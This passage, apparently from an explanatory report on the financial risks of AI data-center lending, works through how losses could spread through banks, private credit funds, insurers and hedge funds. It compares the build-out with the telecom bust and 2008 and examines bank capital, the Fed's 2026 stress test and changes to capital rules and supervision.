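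Without a guarantee, the bank loses about $25 million a year on average, and $500 million in the bust. If one chipmaker guarantees all ten loans in full, but fails in the bust along with the tenants, the average loss falls to $5 million a year. The chipmaker covers every loss in the ordinary years, but the bank still loses $500 million in the bust.

This assumption is harsh for a guarantor as profitable as Nvidia, which might be able to pay much of what it owed even then. But if Nvidia does fail, the guarantee could leave the bank worse off, because ten loans that almost never lose money may encourage it to make ten more. With twenty loans, the average loss is $10 million a year, still well below the original $25 million, but the bust costs the bank $1 billion.

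## How could losses spread through the financial system?

A collapse in AI spending would first hurt shareholders, contractors and the investors who hold the riskiest AI debt. Banks would also lose money on their own loans. They could lose more later if investors had to sell assets quickly, if lenders stopped refinancing sound projects, or if the economy fell into recession. Central banks and other official institutions broadly agree that losses could spread in these ways but disagree about how much damage they would do.

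### When the spending stops

If the five big hyperscalers planned to spend $800 billion in a year and then cut that by 40%, their suppliers would lose $320 billion of sales. That equals about 1% of US GDP, though foreign chip factories would bear part of the loss.

Such a cut could start if disappointing returns make investors pull back, turning the boom into a long investment bust, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). Shortages of electricity and chips could make the bust worse, because they lead companies to sign long contracts for capacity they may not need. The ECB also sees competition from cheaper models as a threat to AI companies' profits, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

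A small version of this happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need much less computing power. The Bank of England noted later that year that shares in many of the companies that supply AI developers fell. No credit trouble followed, but AI companies had borrowed far less at that point.

A hyperscaler saves cash when it stops building, so its suppliers would be hurt first. The BIS singles out the engineering and construction firms that build data centers, because their finances are comparatively weak. For example, suppose a contractor has $2 billion of annual revenue and $1.92 billion of costs. If its revenue fell by 30% and it could cut costs by only 25%, its $80 million profit would become a $40 million loss, before interest on its debts.

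AI labs and neoclouds that depend on circular financing could also run short of money. Cloud companies and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in them. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech on 16 November that paying customers would eventually have to replace this funding, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). If the investors stopped funding them before that happened, some of the labs couldn't pay their computing bills.

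Long leases would slow the decline because hyperscalers would have to keep paying rent. But the BIS warns that many of the leases contain exit clauses and that companies disclose little about the terms. Lenders may therefore not know how well the leases protect them until a tenant tries to leave.

### Borrowers draw their credit lines

A company that fears losing access to credit has good reason to draw on its credit line while it still can. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit, US banks' business loans grew by nearly $500 billion in a few weeks. The banks coped partly because many companies left the borrowed cash on deposit, and partly because the Fed put a huge amount of money into the financial system.

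AI borrowers could not cause a rush of that size by themselves. If the banks' exposure of nearly $1 trillion is mostly commitments, and borrowers have drawn a third of it, about $670 billion remains undrawn. If they drew half of that, the banks would have to lend another $335 billion.

The draws would raise the banks' capital requirements even if every borrower later repaid. US banks must hold capital against their risk-weighted assets, which include half of an undrawn commitment of more than a year but the full amount of a drawn loan. Drawing the $335 billion would therefore add about $168 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets. At a capital ratio of 10%, they would need about $17 billion more capital, or 1% of the large banks' tier 1 capital.

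Who borrows matters more than the total amount. Microsoft would probably not draw on its credit line, but a neocloud that couldn't sell bonds would draw as much as it could, leaving banks with larger loans to their weakest customers.

Banks have more control over construction loans because they can withhold money if the developer misses a condition. But a bank that stops paying is left with an unfinished building as collateral. It may lend another $100 million to complete the site if it expects to lose less that way.

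### Write-downs begin before defaults

US accounting rules require banks to set money aside for the losses they expect over a loan's life. A bank's capital can therefore fall while the borrower is still paying.

In the earlier example, the developer with the $100 million credit line would owe $65 million at default, and the bank would lose 40% of that. If the line has a year left and the bank raises its estimate of the chance of default from 2% to 20%, its expected loss rises from $520,000 to $5.2 million. The bank has to deduct the extra $4.7 million from its profit immediately.

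Barr said he was less concerned about these direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had strong capital. His first reason is weaker than it was a year ago, because AI companies have borrowed so much in 2026. But bond investors supplied most of the money, so his conclusion is still plausible.

### Who holds the riskier debt

The four kinds of investors that Lichtenberg names as holders of the riskier debt would take many of the early losses, but they differ in how quickly they might have to sell. (High-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, are rated below investment grade.)

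| Holder | Where its money comes from | What could force it to sell |
|---|---|---|
| High-yield bond funds | Investors who can usually withdraw on any day | Withdrawals |
| Life insurers | Policyholders, most of whom would pay a penalty to leave early | Large losses, a rating cut or a wave of cancelled policies |
| Business development companies | Shareholders, bondholders and banks | Withdrawals, if the company allows them, or debts falling due |
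| Other private-debt vehicles | Large investors who commit money for years, and often banks | A bank's demand for repayment or more collateral |

Life insurers are the slowest to pull their money out, but they have little room to absorb losses. The largest insurers' debts and other obligations are close to historic highs relative to their capital, according to 樊's account of the Fed report. Business development companies were already under strain in the fall. Their share prices had dropped, investors were taking out more than they put in, and the companies were still limiting withdrawals.

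Direct lending funds, which make most private credit loans, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios, according to the BIS. A fund with that share and $1 billion of loans would lose $75 million if half of its AI and technology loans became worthless. If the fund were financed half by debt and half by investors, the investors would lose 15% of their money and the fund's bank would lose nothing.

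That average is reassuring, but it combines funds whose share of AI loans ranges from almost none to nearly all. It also includes loans to software companies, which could fail for the opposite reason. The BIS found that software companies often borrow from more than one business development company, so a single default can cause losses at several of these lenders at once.

### Forced sales

When investors sell AI debt at a loss, they lower the price of the AI debt that others hold. If investors can't sell their AI debt, they have to sell other assets instead.

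A high-yield fund might hold $10 billion of bonds, a tenth of them from AI companies. If investors withdraw $2 billion and nobody wants the AI bonds, the fund sells $2 billion of bonds from airlines, hospitals and retailers, and the prices of those bonds fall too. AI debt then makes up 12.5% of the fund, which gives the remaining investors another reason to leave.

Hedge funds could have to sell much faster because many of them borrow heavily. If a hedge fund has $1 billion of its own money and borrows $4 billion, it can hold $5 billion of shares. If their price falls by 5%, the shares are worth $4.75 billion and the fund's own money shrinks to $750 million. To get back to five dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, the fund has to sell $1 billion of shares, about a fifth of its holdings, probably while other funds are selling too.

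Barr considers this a serious danger. Hedge funds' borrowing relative to their capital is the highest since the Fed's data begin in 2013, according to 樊, and a small number of funds account for much of it. But these funds also trade government bonds and interest-rate contracts, so their total borrowing doesn't show how much they have bet on AI. Barr said banks should keep monitoring their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions.

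A single investor's failure can cause large losses at several banks. Archegos Capital Management used bank financing to make very large bets on a few shares, several of them in technology companies. When it couldn't meet its banks' demands for cash in March 2021, the banks sold what they could and together lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. The Bank of England cites the case as evidence that the financial system can contain debt nobody has noticed. Each bank knew about its own loans to Archegos, but not how much Archegos had borrowed elsewhere.

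In a milder recent example, hedge funds reducing their debts contributed to a rise in French government bond yields in 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026). The disruption hardly spread to other markets, including Britain's.

A round of forced selling can stop if investors with cash buy once prices are low enough, or if funds limit withdrawals. But those limits can be hard to enforce. The BIS reports that some direct lending funds sold assets to repay investors even though no contract required it, presumably to protect their reputations.

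Central banks can also step in. In March 2020, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and the market began to recover weeks before the Fed had bought any. The Fed might be slower to act in an AI bust if inflation were high, because buying bonds could work against higher interest rates. But the Bank of England did both in 2022, buying government bonds to calm the market while it was raising rates.

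Zhang Tao, the BIS's chief representative for Asia and the Pacific, said a correction could be "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so many parts of the system are connected (Wu, 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*). This is convincing for shares and publicly traded bonds, but less so for private loans, because losses on them can take a long time to appear.

### Sound projects lose their lenders

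Even a data center with a reliable tenant needs someone to refinance its construction loan, and lenders in a panic struggle to tell good projects from bad ones. If nine out of ten data centers are sound and the tenth will cost its lender half of the loan, the average loss is 5%. A lender that can't identify the bad one has to charge all ten for that loss, and the sound borrowers may refuse to pay. If they leave the market, the weak borrowers remain, and the lender has even more reason to stop lending.

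Higher interest rates could also prevent sound borrowers from refinancing. At about 9.1%, payments on the $1 billion site's $800 million loan would use up all of the site's rent, so no lender would refinance the loan at that rate.

Complicated financing makes it harder to tell the projects apart. Barr warned that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts," because investors don't know where the risk is. The BIS also worries that borrowers might have pledged the same asset to several lenders. Even a rumor of this could make lenders recheck their documents before renewing loans to honest developers.

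A fall in share prices can set off the same reaction. When US shares fall, the extra yield that investors demand on corporate bonds tends to rise, especially for junk bonds. Very large moves in both markets at once are rare in the BIS's data, which go back to 1997, and the clearest cases are October 2008 and March 2020. The BIS thinks an AI bust could be similarly disruptive and could freeze corporate credit well beyond the technology industry.

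The existing lender can usually prevent the worst outcome by extending the loan. The Oracle-linked loans in Texas and Wisconsin already allow two extra years. A hyperscaler with enough cash could also buy the building it rents. Extensions let sound projects continue, but a bank that expected repayment in 2029 may not get its money back until 2031, leaving it less able to lend to others.

### Less credit for everyone else

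If a bank loses $1 billion of capital and wants to keep capital at 10% of its risk-weighted assets, it has to raise new capital or shrink those assets by $10 billion. Selling shares is expensive in a panic, so the bank may turn down loans to manufacturers and restaurants that have nothing to do with AI.

In the last quarter of 2008, new lending to large US companies fell by nearly half from the previous quarter. Some companies borrowed less because they no longer wanted to invest, so banks' reluctance to lend explains only part of the fall.

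The BIS is more concerned about small and mid-sized companies, many of which now borrow from private credit funds. These companies can't sell bonds as Microsoft can, so they would have few alternatives if the funds and the banks stopped lending at the same time. They also employ a large share of the workforce. A bank with capital well above its required minimum can take losses without cutting its lending, so the amount of extra capital it holds matters to borrowers and their employees as well as to its shareholders.

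### Share prices and the wider economy

Lower share prices could reduce spending by making investors feel poorer, even if banks did not cut lending. Thirty AI-related companies made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500 in October 2025, up from 26% in late 2022, according to the Bank of England, which used a JPMorgan list. US shares account for about 64% of a leading global index, so investors in other countries would feel poorer too.

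Economists often assume that households cut their annual spending by 2 to 4 cents for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose. At that rate, if US households lost $10 trillion, they would spend $200 billion to $400 billion less a year. Together with the hyperscalers' $320 billion cut, this would come to about 2% of US GDP, before counting job losses or the accompanying drop in imports.

The BIS expects a fall in share prices to reduce household spending more sharply than in the past, because households hold more shares relative to their income and wealth. Furman expects a fairly small effect, because households didn't spend much more when the market rose and so have less to cut. Both could be partly right, since households have more to lose than in 2000, but the rich own most of the shares and can absorb losses without changing how they live.

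A recession could cost banks more than losses on the AI loans themselves. Based on S&P Global's figures, US banks have about $13.5 trillion of loans in total. If a recession raised losses on all of them by one percentage point, the banks would lose $135 billion. They would have to lose 41% of the roughly $330 billion that AI borrowers may owe them to lose the same amount.

This part of the sequence is also the slowest, so governments and central banks have the most time to respond, but their means may be limited. The ECB reports that major central banks have been raising interest rates, and the Bank of England warns that high public debt reduces governments' capacity to deal with new shocks.

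### Where the official scenarios disagree

The main official accounts put the greatest danger in different places.

| Source | Main route from an AI bust to wider trouble | View of the banks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England staff, October 2025 | Falling share prices, hidden debt and weaker investment | Their exposure would grow if AI companies borrowed more |
| BIS, June 2026 | An investment bust, then a credit freeze and withdrawals from private funds | Exposed through private credit funds and insurers |
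| Barr, November 2026 | Forced sales by hedge funds, then weaker investment and spending | Strong capital at the largest banks would limit the spread |
| ECB, November 2026 | Debt that carries losses from the stock market into other markets | Not materially exposed in the euro area, but closely linked to nonbanks |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | Several weaknesses that cause trouble at the same time | Stress could reach banks that finance indebted investors |

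Barr and the BIS disagree most clearly about debt. Barr finds it limited enough to make direct losses a lesser concern, while the BIS thinks it could help freeze the whole corporate credit market. Barr's argument doesn't rule out the BIS scenario, because investors who fear large losses could panic even if banks have lent too little to lose much.

The warnings have become stronger as borrowing has grown. In October 2025, Bank of England staff thought that a fall in AI shares wouldn't necessarily cause severe financial trouble, because the boom had mainly been in the stock market. A month later, Fed official Philip Jefferson said that AI lacked the hallmarks of the dot-com bubble, and his colleague Lisa Cook said that its funding didn't resemble the risks behind the Great Recession, according to Treasury Today. By November 2026, the Bank of England considered it "increasingly likely for stress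 in one area to propagate to another."

The BIS also appears to have changed its position, though this is less clear. In a January 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate," a much milder assessment than the June report's. But the bulletin gives its authors' own views, so the contrast may reflect disagreement among BIS economists rather than a change in the BIS's position.

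Like the others, the Kansas City Fed sees a risk of a disorderly fall in prices, but it also worries that AI investment could bring lasting structural changes. Its president, Jeff Schmid, has asked whether AI is becoming too big to fail, according to The Next Web's *The Fed can't agree on how worried to be*. If lenders came to expect a government rescue, they would take more risk, and the losses in a bust would be larger.

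The ECB considers banks well placed to absorb shocks but sees some nonbanks as more vulnerable, with fewer safeguards against system-wide risks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). It judges euro-area banks' direct exposure to be immaterial, but that may not hold for the American banks that arranged many of the loans.

More detailed US estimates may follow. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the Fed's staff had begun to model outcomes ranging from a growth boom to an AI disappointment.

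### The telecom bust

Between 2000 and 2002, lenders lost large sums on telecom companies, but the US banking system remained sound. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, with about $41 billion of debt, followed in July in what was then the largest US bankruptcy. In the worst 12 months, about one in ten junk-rated companies defaulted.

Some banks were hurt, including JPMorgan, whose losses on loans to telecom and cable companies almost wiped out its profit in the third quarter of 2002. But US banks as a whole earned record profits that year, and only 15 insured banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined. The 2001 recession lasted eight months, and the Bank of England describes it as mild and driven by falling business investment.

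Bondholders and shareholders took much of the loss in the telecom bust, and they had mostly bought with their own money. A pension fund that owned WorldCom's bonds lost money when they collapsed, but it had no overnight loan to repay. Banks had also sold parts of their telecom loans to others.

During the telecom bust, the Fed helped a great deal by cutting its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001. Cheap mortgages supported house prices and consumer spending while companies were cutting back. The Fed might not be able to give as much help in an AI bust. If inflation stayed high, it would have to choose between fighting inflation and supporting the economy.

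At least the largest AI companies have more cash than the telecom companies had in the investment cycle that began in 1995. According to Barr, the large cloud companies' cumulative capital spending and borrowing had not yet passed the telecom companies' totals from that cycle.

WorldCom also complicates Furman's point that lenders are safer when they are nervous. The company had an investment-grade rating until May 2002, two months before it went bankrupt. Accounting fraud had hidden its condition, so it isn't a typical case. But it shows that investors who are rightly nervous about an industry's weak companies can still misjudge one that seems strong.

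### 2008

The losses of 2008 began with a fairly small group of loans. American subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit, totaled about $1.3 trillion in early 2007. Public debt tied to AI is now more than $1.1 trillion, so its modest size does not prove that it is harmless.

The mortgage losses caused a crisis because they fell on firms that had little capital and relied on short-term borrowing. Some firms held assets worth 30 to 40 times their capital, according to Furman, and financed long-term loans with money they had to borrow again every night. At 30 times, a 3.3% loss on the assets wipes out the firm's capital, so its lenders may refuse to renew their loans after a loss of 1%.

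Business development companies, by contrast, have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity. One could lose half of its assets before its lenders lost anything, and most of its debt doesn't fall due overnight. US law generally stops it from taking on new debt once it owes twice its equity, which would happen if it lost 25% of its assets. Losses could therefore end its new lending long before they threatened its banks.

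Households are also in better financial shape than in 2008. Their debt has fallen from a peak of about 98% of GDP that year to 66%, and debt payments take 11% of their income, down from 16%. In 2008, falling house prices hit families who were already struggling with their mortgages. An AI bust would cost many families part of their savings, but fewer of them would be close to default.

Data-center investment is also smaller than the housing boom was. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts it at less than half of housing's 2005 peak of 6.6% of GDP, according to The Next Web. Furman concedes that other measures, including share valuations and business debt, are worse than in 2007.

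| Feature | Telecom bust | 2008 | AI build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What borrowers financed | Networks built ahead of demand | Houses | Data centers and chips, partly ahead of demand |
| Main holders of the losses | Bondholders, shareholders and some banks | Banks, investment banks and funds | Probably shareholders, bond investors, insurers and private funds |
| Holders' own debts | Mostly low | Extremely high at some firms | About equal to equity at business development companies, high at some hedge funds |
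| Interest rates | The Fed cut them quickly | The Fed cut them almost to zero | Major central banks have been raising them |

In most respects, AI lending looks more like the telecom boom than the lead-up to the 2008 crisis. Companies are borrowing to build expensive equipment before they know how much customers will pay for it, and long-term investors hold most of the debt. But as in 2008, banks lend to the lenders, outsiders can't easily trace the losses, and some hedge funds finance large positions with short-term loans.

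Furman compares the AI build-out to the homebuilding of the 2000s, not to the mortgage securities. He thinks that without those securities, the end of the housing boom would have caused a severe fall in construction but no financial crisis. The comparison would be less reassuring if highly rated data-center bonds were widely used as collateral for overnight loans. A small fall in their price could then force heavily indebted holders to sell within a day, even if every tenant was still paying rent.

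## Could the banks absorb the losses?

As a group, the large US banks could probably absorb even heavy losses on AI loans. They have about $1.8 trillion of tier 1 capital and would lose $240 billion under fairly harsh assumptions. A bank with far more AI loans than average could still get into serious trouble. The Fed's annual stress test doesn't include an AI collapse.

### How much capital the banks have

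At the end of 2025, the 32 banks in the stress test had tier 1 capital equal to 14.2% of their $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*. That is about $1.79 trillion, slightly more than the Chicago Fed's ratios imply and about $1 trillion more than the legal minimum of 6%.

Regulators pay most attention to a narrower measure, common equity tier 1 (CET1), which leaves out preferred shares. The banks' CET1 ratio was 12.8%, against a minimum of 4.5%. Each bank also needs a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, and the most important banks face a further surcharge, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. A bank that meets the minimum but not these added requirements can keep operating, but the rules limit its dividends and bonuses.

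The banks' CET1 ratio fell from 13.2% to 12.8% during 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), though it stayed in line with the past decade. At the banks' current size, 0.4 percentage points is about $50 billion of capital.

In its November 2026 stability report, the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient, EconoTimes reports. It had used the same words in May, before it published the figure of nearly $1 trillion for AI exposure. The judgment rests largely on capital ratios, which leave out some losses. At the end of 2025, banks' bonds were worth $300 billion less than their book value, according to the Federal Reserve. The November report described the losses on fixed-rate assets as still sizable, and Treasury yields had risen markedly since the spring, according to 樊. Higher yields reduce the value of bonds banks already own.

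A good capital ratio makes a bank less likely to fail but doesn't rule failure out. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a CET1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, but the bank failed the following March after depositors, many of them technology companies, panicked over bond losses that the ratio didn't include.

### An illustrative loss

Suppose the software, energy and semiconductor companies in the Chicago Fed's study drew all $450 billion of their commitments. If 20% of that debt defaulted and the banks lost 40% of what they were owed on it, the loss would be:

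$450 billion × 0.20 × 0.40 = $36 billion

A bank with commitments equal to 25% of its tier 1 capital, the average in the study, would lose 2% of that capital. The table repeats the calculation for the Fed's $1 trillion figure and for harsher assumptions. The last column compares each loss with the 2024 profits of all federally insured US banks, about $268 billion.

| Exposure, fully drawn | Share that defaults | Share lost on default | Loss | Share of tier 1 capital | Months of profit |
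|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 billion | 20% | 40% | $36 billion | 2% | 2 |
| $1 trillion | 20% | 40% | $80 billion | 4% | 4 |
| $450 billion | 40% | 60% | $108 billion | 6% | 5 |
| $1 trillion | 40% | 60% | $240 billion | 13% | 11 |
| $1 trillion | 60% | 70% | $420 billion | 24% | 19 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and even the mildest assumptions are severe in some ways. Insurance prices implied about a 20% chance that CoreWeave would default within one year, and here a 20% default rate applies to every borrower, including Microsoft. If half of the $1 trillion went to hyperscalers and utilities that kept paying, an overall default rate of 40% would mean that 80% of the remaining debt defaulted. The calculation also assumes that borrowers draw every dollar, although companies in the Chicago Fed's study had drawn only a third.

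The loss rate is less extreme. A 40% loss on a fifth of the loans is 8% of the total, a little less than the 9% the Fed's stress test projects for ordinary business loans in a deep recession. An AI bust could easily be worse than that for AI borrowers, so the harsher rows deserve more attention than the first.

In the last row, the banks' tier 1 ratio would fall from 14.2% to about 11%. Even if they lost the entire $1 trillion, the ratio would stay just above the 6% minimum. But depositors and other lenders would probably start to leave the weakest banks long before losses got that large.

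Banks can also cover losses from their earnings, especially if the losses arrive over several years. Their return on equity stayed within its usual range through 2025, so 2024 is still a reasonable guide to profits. But the losses could arrive quickly, because accounting rules make banks set money aside as soon as they expect a default.

### What the calculation leaves out

The $450 billion excludes loans to private credit funds. If the funds' AI loans lost half their value, banks would lose an estimated $30 billion, roughly, or $45 billion if the losses fell unevenly. Adding $30 billion to the first row would raise the loss to $66 billion, still less than 4% of tier 1 capital. The $1 trillion already includes some of this lending, so adding the full $30 billion there would count part of it twice.

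The table also excludes trading losses. A hedge fund with large bets on AI shares could fail while owing money to several banks, as Archegos did in 2021. In the 2026 stress test, the ten banks most active in these markets lost $37 billion from trading and the failure of trading partners.

A general recession would probably cost banks more than either. In the stress test, banks lose $203 billion on credit card loans alone, more than they would lose in any of the first three rows of the table. An AI bust that put millions of people out of work could therefore cause credit card losses even at a bank that had never financed a data center.

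The calculation also spreads the loss evenly across all banks, but real losses would be concentrated in some of them. Suppose banks with a fifth of the total capital had made all the AI loans. A $36 billion loss would then take 10% of their capital, and a $240 billion loss would take 67%. The larger loss would cut their tier 1 ratio from 14.2% to below 5%, which is under the legal minimum. The other banks would lose nothing directly.

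Lending limits and syndication make such extreme concentration unlikely. But the average doesn't show how banks differ, and the Fed hasn't published AI exposure for individual banks.

### How the stress test works

Each year, the Fed estimates how a hypothetical severe recession would affect large banks. The biggest banks take part every year and most of the smaller ones every other year. The Fed's scenario covers 28 economic and financial variables, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The banks supply data on their loans and other assets, and the Fed's own models project the banks' losses, revenue and capital over nine quarters.

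The stress test result normally helps set each bank's capital requirement. The stress capital buffer is roughly the fall in the bank's CET1 ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9% and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5%. It then needs a CET1 ratio of at least 8%, plus any surcharge.

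The 2026 recession begins with "an abrupt decline in risk appetite," in the words of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. Investors sell risky assets, companies cut jobs and investment, and property prices collapse. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the scenario with the previous year's:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
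| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Fall in commercial real estate prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Peak extra yield on BBB-rated corporate bonds | 5.0 points | 5.7 points |

The Fed described the two scenarios as similar in severity. The 2026 scenario is probably harder for a bank with many AI loans, because share prices, commercial property and corporate bonds all do worse in it.

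### The 2026 results

The 32 banks lost $708 billion in the test, and all of them stayed above their minimum CET1 requirements. Their combined CET1 ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8% to 11.2%, and then recovered to 12.7%. The largest fall of the past seven years was 2.8 points, in 2024, according to S&P Global (2026).

The ratio falls so little because the banks keep earning money. The Fed projects that they would earn $719 billion before loan losses over the nine quarters, or about $320 billion a year. That would just cover their losses and additions to reserves, leaving a combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion. But 17 of the 32 banks would lose money over the period, and First Citizens would end with a ratio of 6.7%, the lowest of the group.

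The six banks that Crosman lists among the largest backers of data centers all start with more capital than they need:

| Bank | CET1 ratio, end of 2025 | Lowest ratio in the test | Loss rate on business loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 11.4% | 9.9% | 6.5% |
| Citigroup | 13.2% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 14.3% | 11.4% | 17.2% |
| JPMorganChase | 14.6% | 12.6% | 13.2% |
| Morgan Stanley | 15.0% | 12.5% | 48.5% |
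| Wells Fargo | 10.6% | 9.2% | 7.9% |

Morgan Stanley's 48.5% loss rate must apply to a small group of loans, because the bank loses only 3.3% on its loans as a whole. The results don't show how much of any bank's loss comes from AI borrowers.

### Does it test an AI collapse?

The scenario resembles an AI collapse in several ways. Share prices fall by more than half, companies cut investment, and weaker borrowers pay much more for credit. Banks with large trading or custody businesses also have to survive the failure of their largest trading partner, which could be similar to the failure of a hedge fund ruined by AI shares.

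But none of the scenario's 28 variables is specific to AI. It has one price index for all commercial real estate, so it can't represent a 70% fall in data center values while apartment building values hold steady. It includes no price for used chips and no default by OpenAI or Oracle. Global Finance's *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (2026) calls the scenario "a hypothetical real estate Armageddon," which describes its emphasis fairly well.

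Interest rates could also differ from those in the scenario, where the three-month Treasury bill rate falls to 0.1%. That drop would make it easier for borrowers to refinance if lenders passed it on. In an AI bust, inflation might keep rates high instead. Higher rates would hurt developers and reduce the value of banks' bonds, but they would also increase the interest banks earn, so the overall effect on the banks is uncertain.

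EconoTimes writes that the annual stress test evaluates large banks' AI exposures. But the 2026 test used their balance sheets from 31 December 2025, so it missed every loan made during 2026, when AI borrowing was growing fastest.

Still, the results are some evidence of how the banks would fare in an AI bust. Adding the $240 billion loss from the table to the test's $708 billion would reduce the banks' lowest CET1 ratio from 11.2% to about 9.3%. This counts some losses twice, because the test already includes losses on AI loans made before 2026. The banks as a group would remain well above the 4.5% minimum, though a weak bank with many AI loans might not.

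Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, asks whether a test that banks keep passing so easily is severe enough. A good result could mean that banks are strong or that the test is lenient. The banks' starting capital ratios suggest that they are strong, since 12.8% is high whatever the test assumes. Their ratios also fell less in the test than in earlier years, but this is weaker evidence of strength, because it is partly due to strong recent earnings, which the Fed's models carry forward into the simulated recession.

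### Changes to the capital rules

Stress test results normally determine banks' capital buffers, with weaker results leading to higher buffers. The 2026 results did not change the buffers because the Fed had voted in February to keep the existing ones until 2027, when it plans to use models that reflect public comments.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September to average stress test results over two years and to seek public comment on scenarios and models every year. If a bank's capital ratio fell by 2 percentage points in one test and 4 in the next, its buffer would now reflect the average of 3 points instead of the latest result of 4. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference is $5 billion of capital.

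Averaging test results across years makes capital requirements steadier, so a bank is less likely to cut lending suddenly after one bad result. It also makes the requirements slower to respond when a bank's risks are growing. A data-center loan made in January 2026 will first appear in the balance sheets for the 2027 test, and averaging that test's result with an earlier year's would dilute the loan's effect on the bank's buffer.

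Publishing the models has a similar tradeoff. Outsiders can find mistakes in them, but banks can also learn which loans are riskier than the models estimate and make more of those. If the models treated a half-built data center like a warehouse, for example, a bank could take on a lot of construction risk without needing much more capital.

The Fed was also reviewing its leverage rules, the surcharge on the largest banks and the international Basel III standards in late 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Leverage rules require banks to hold capital against all their assets, however safe. In November 2025, regulators finalized a looser leverage rule for the largest banks. It lowered capital requirements for their parent companies by less than 2%, but freed more than $200 billion at their banking subsidiaries. Most of that capital has to stay within the group because the parent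 still needs it.

The looser leverage rule probably does little to encourage AI lending, because it mainly reduces the capital banks need to hold safe assets. Under a 5% leverage requirement, a bank needs $5 billion of capital for $100 billion of Treasury bonds, even though the risk-based rules require none. For $100 billion of business loans, a bank that holds capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets already needs $10 billion, so the leverage requirement makes no difference.

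### More lending or a thinner cushion?

A cut in the risk-based requirements would matter much more. Each percentage point cut would free about $126 billion of capital across the 32 banks. If they hold capital equal to 10% of their risk-weighted assets, that would support about $1.26 trillion of additional business loans.

Supporters of lower capital requirements argue that the change would let banks finance more investment. It could also bring back some loans from private credit funds, where supervisors can see less of the lending. The stress test results give the supporters' case some support, since the banks finish a hypothetical deep recession with far more capital than the legal minimum.

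But a bank can pay the money out to shareholders instead of lending it, which shrinks the cushion without funding any loans. The $126 billion is more than the loss in any of the first three rows of the table, so a one-point cut could remove more protection than a moderate AI bust would use up.

Fed governor Michael Barr warned in June 2026 that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could create a credit "sugar high" that encourages excessive risk-taking (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*). His argument is stronger in the case of AI because banks that use the extra room to lend during a boom will have more loans and less spare capital when it ends.

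The argument for lower capital requirements would be stronger if supervisors could measure banks' AI exposure well. Extra capital protects a bank against losses that nobody has identified, and AI lending could produce such losses because its funds are opaque and its guarantees overlap.

### Lighter supervision

Capital rules apply to every large bank, but supervisors can also press an individual bank to change a risky practice before it causes losses. In October 2025, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Fed would cut its supervision division by about 30%. That December, two other federal regulators withdrew 2013 guidance discouraging loans that would leave a company with debt of more than six times its earnings. The withdrawal could make it easier for banks to lend to some of the indebted software companies in the Chicago Fed's figures.

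Bowman argues that examiners should concentrate on serious financial risks and spend less time on paperwork. Lending to AI companies seems to be such a risk, so her approach could in principle lead them to scrutinize it more closely.

Barr, by contrast, warned in a November 2025 speech that recent and proposed changes were weakening supervision, and that examiners might not act until a bank had suffered serious harm. He objected to a proposal to let a bank's own auditors confirm that it had fixed its problems. He also criticized the erosion of horizontal reviews, in which examiners compare how several banks handle the same risk.

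Such reviews would be especially useful for AI, because they could reveal a developer that several banks had financed through different funds.

### What supervisors have done about AI loans

In February 2026, the European Central Bank asked a small number of banks for more details of their lending to areas such as data centers, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. At least one bank took the request as a signal to be cautious. The ECB was also holding workshops on how banks use generative AI, and authorities were asking what banks would do if a cloud provider suddenly became unavailable.

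One banker told Bloomberg that mapping the firm's AI exposure was complicated because it had to include links such as the data centers' electricity suppliers.

The Fed already receives details of large banks' business loans every quarter, so its 2026 inquiries have focused on private credit, where the share of lending that goes to AI is hardest to see.

Fed officials have also paid more attention to AI in general. Barr (2026), in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, noted that it was his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. Fed chair Kevin Warsh has also asked staff to plan for attacks on critical infrastructure, among other AI outcomes, according to Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*. Such planning could help the Fed respond to a crisis, but it doesn't by itself require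 banks to hold more capital or lend less.

So far, US supervisors appear to have relied on questions, monitoring and the general stress test. They don't seem to have announced a limit on AI lending or a capital charge specific to it. A limit would be hard to write, because the same rule could cover a safe credit line to Microsoft and a risky construction loan to a new developer.

### What critics still want

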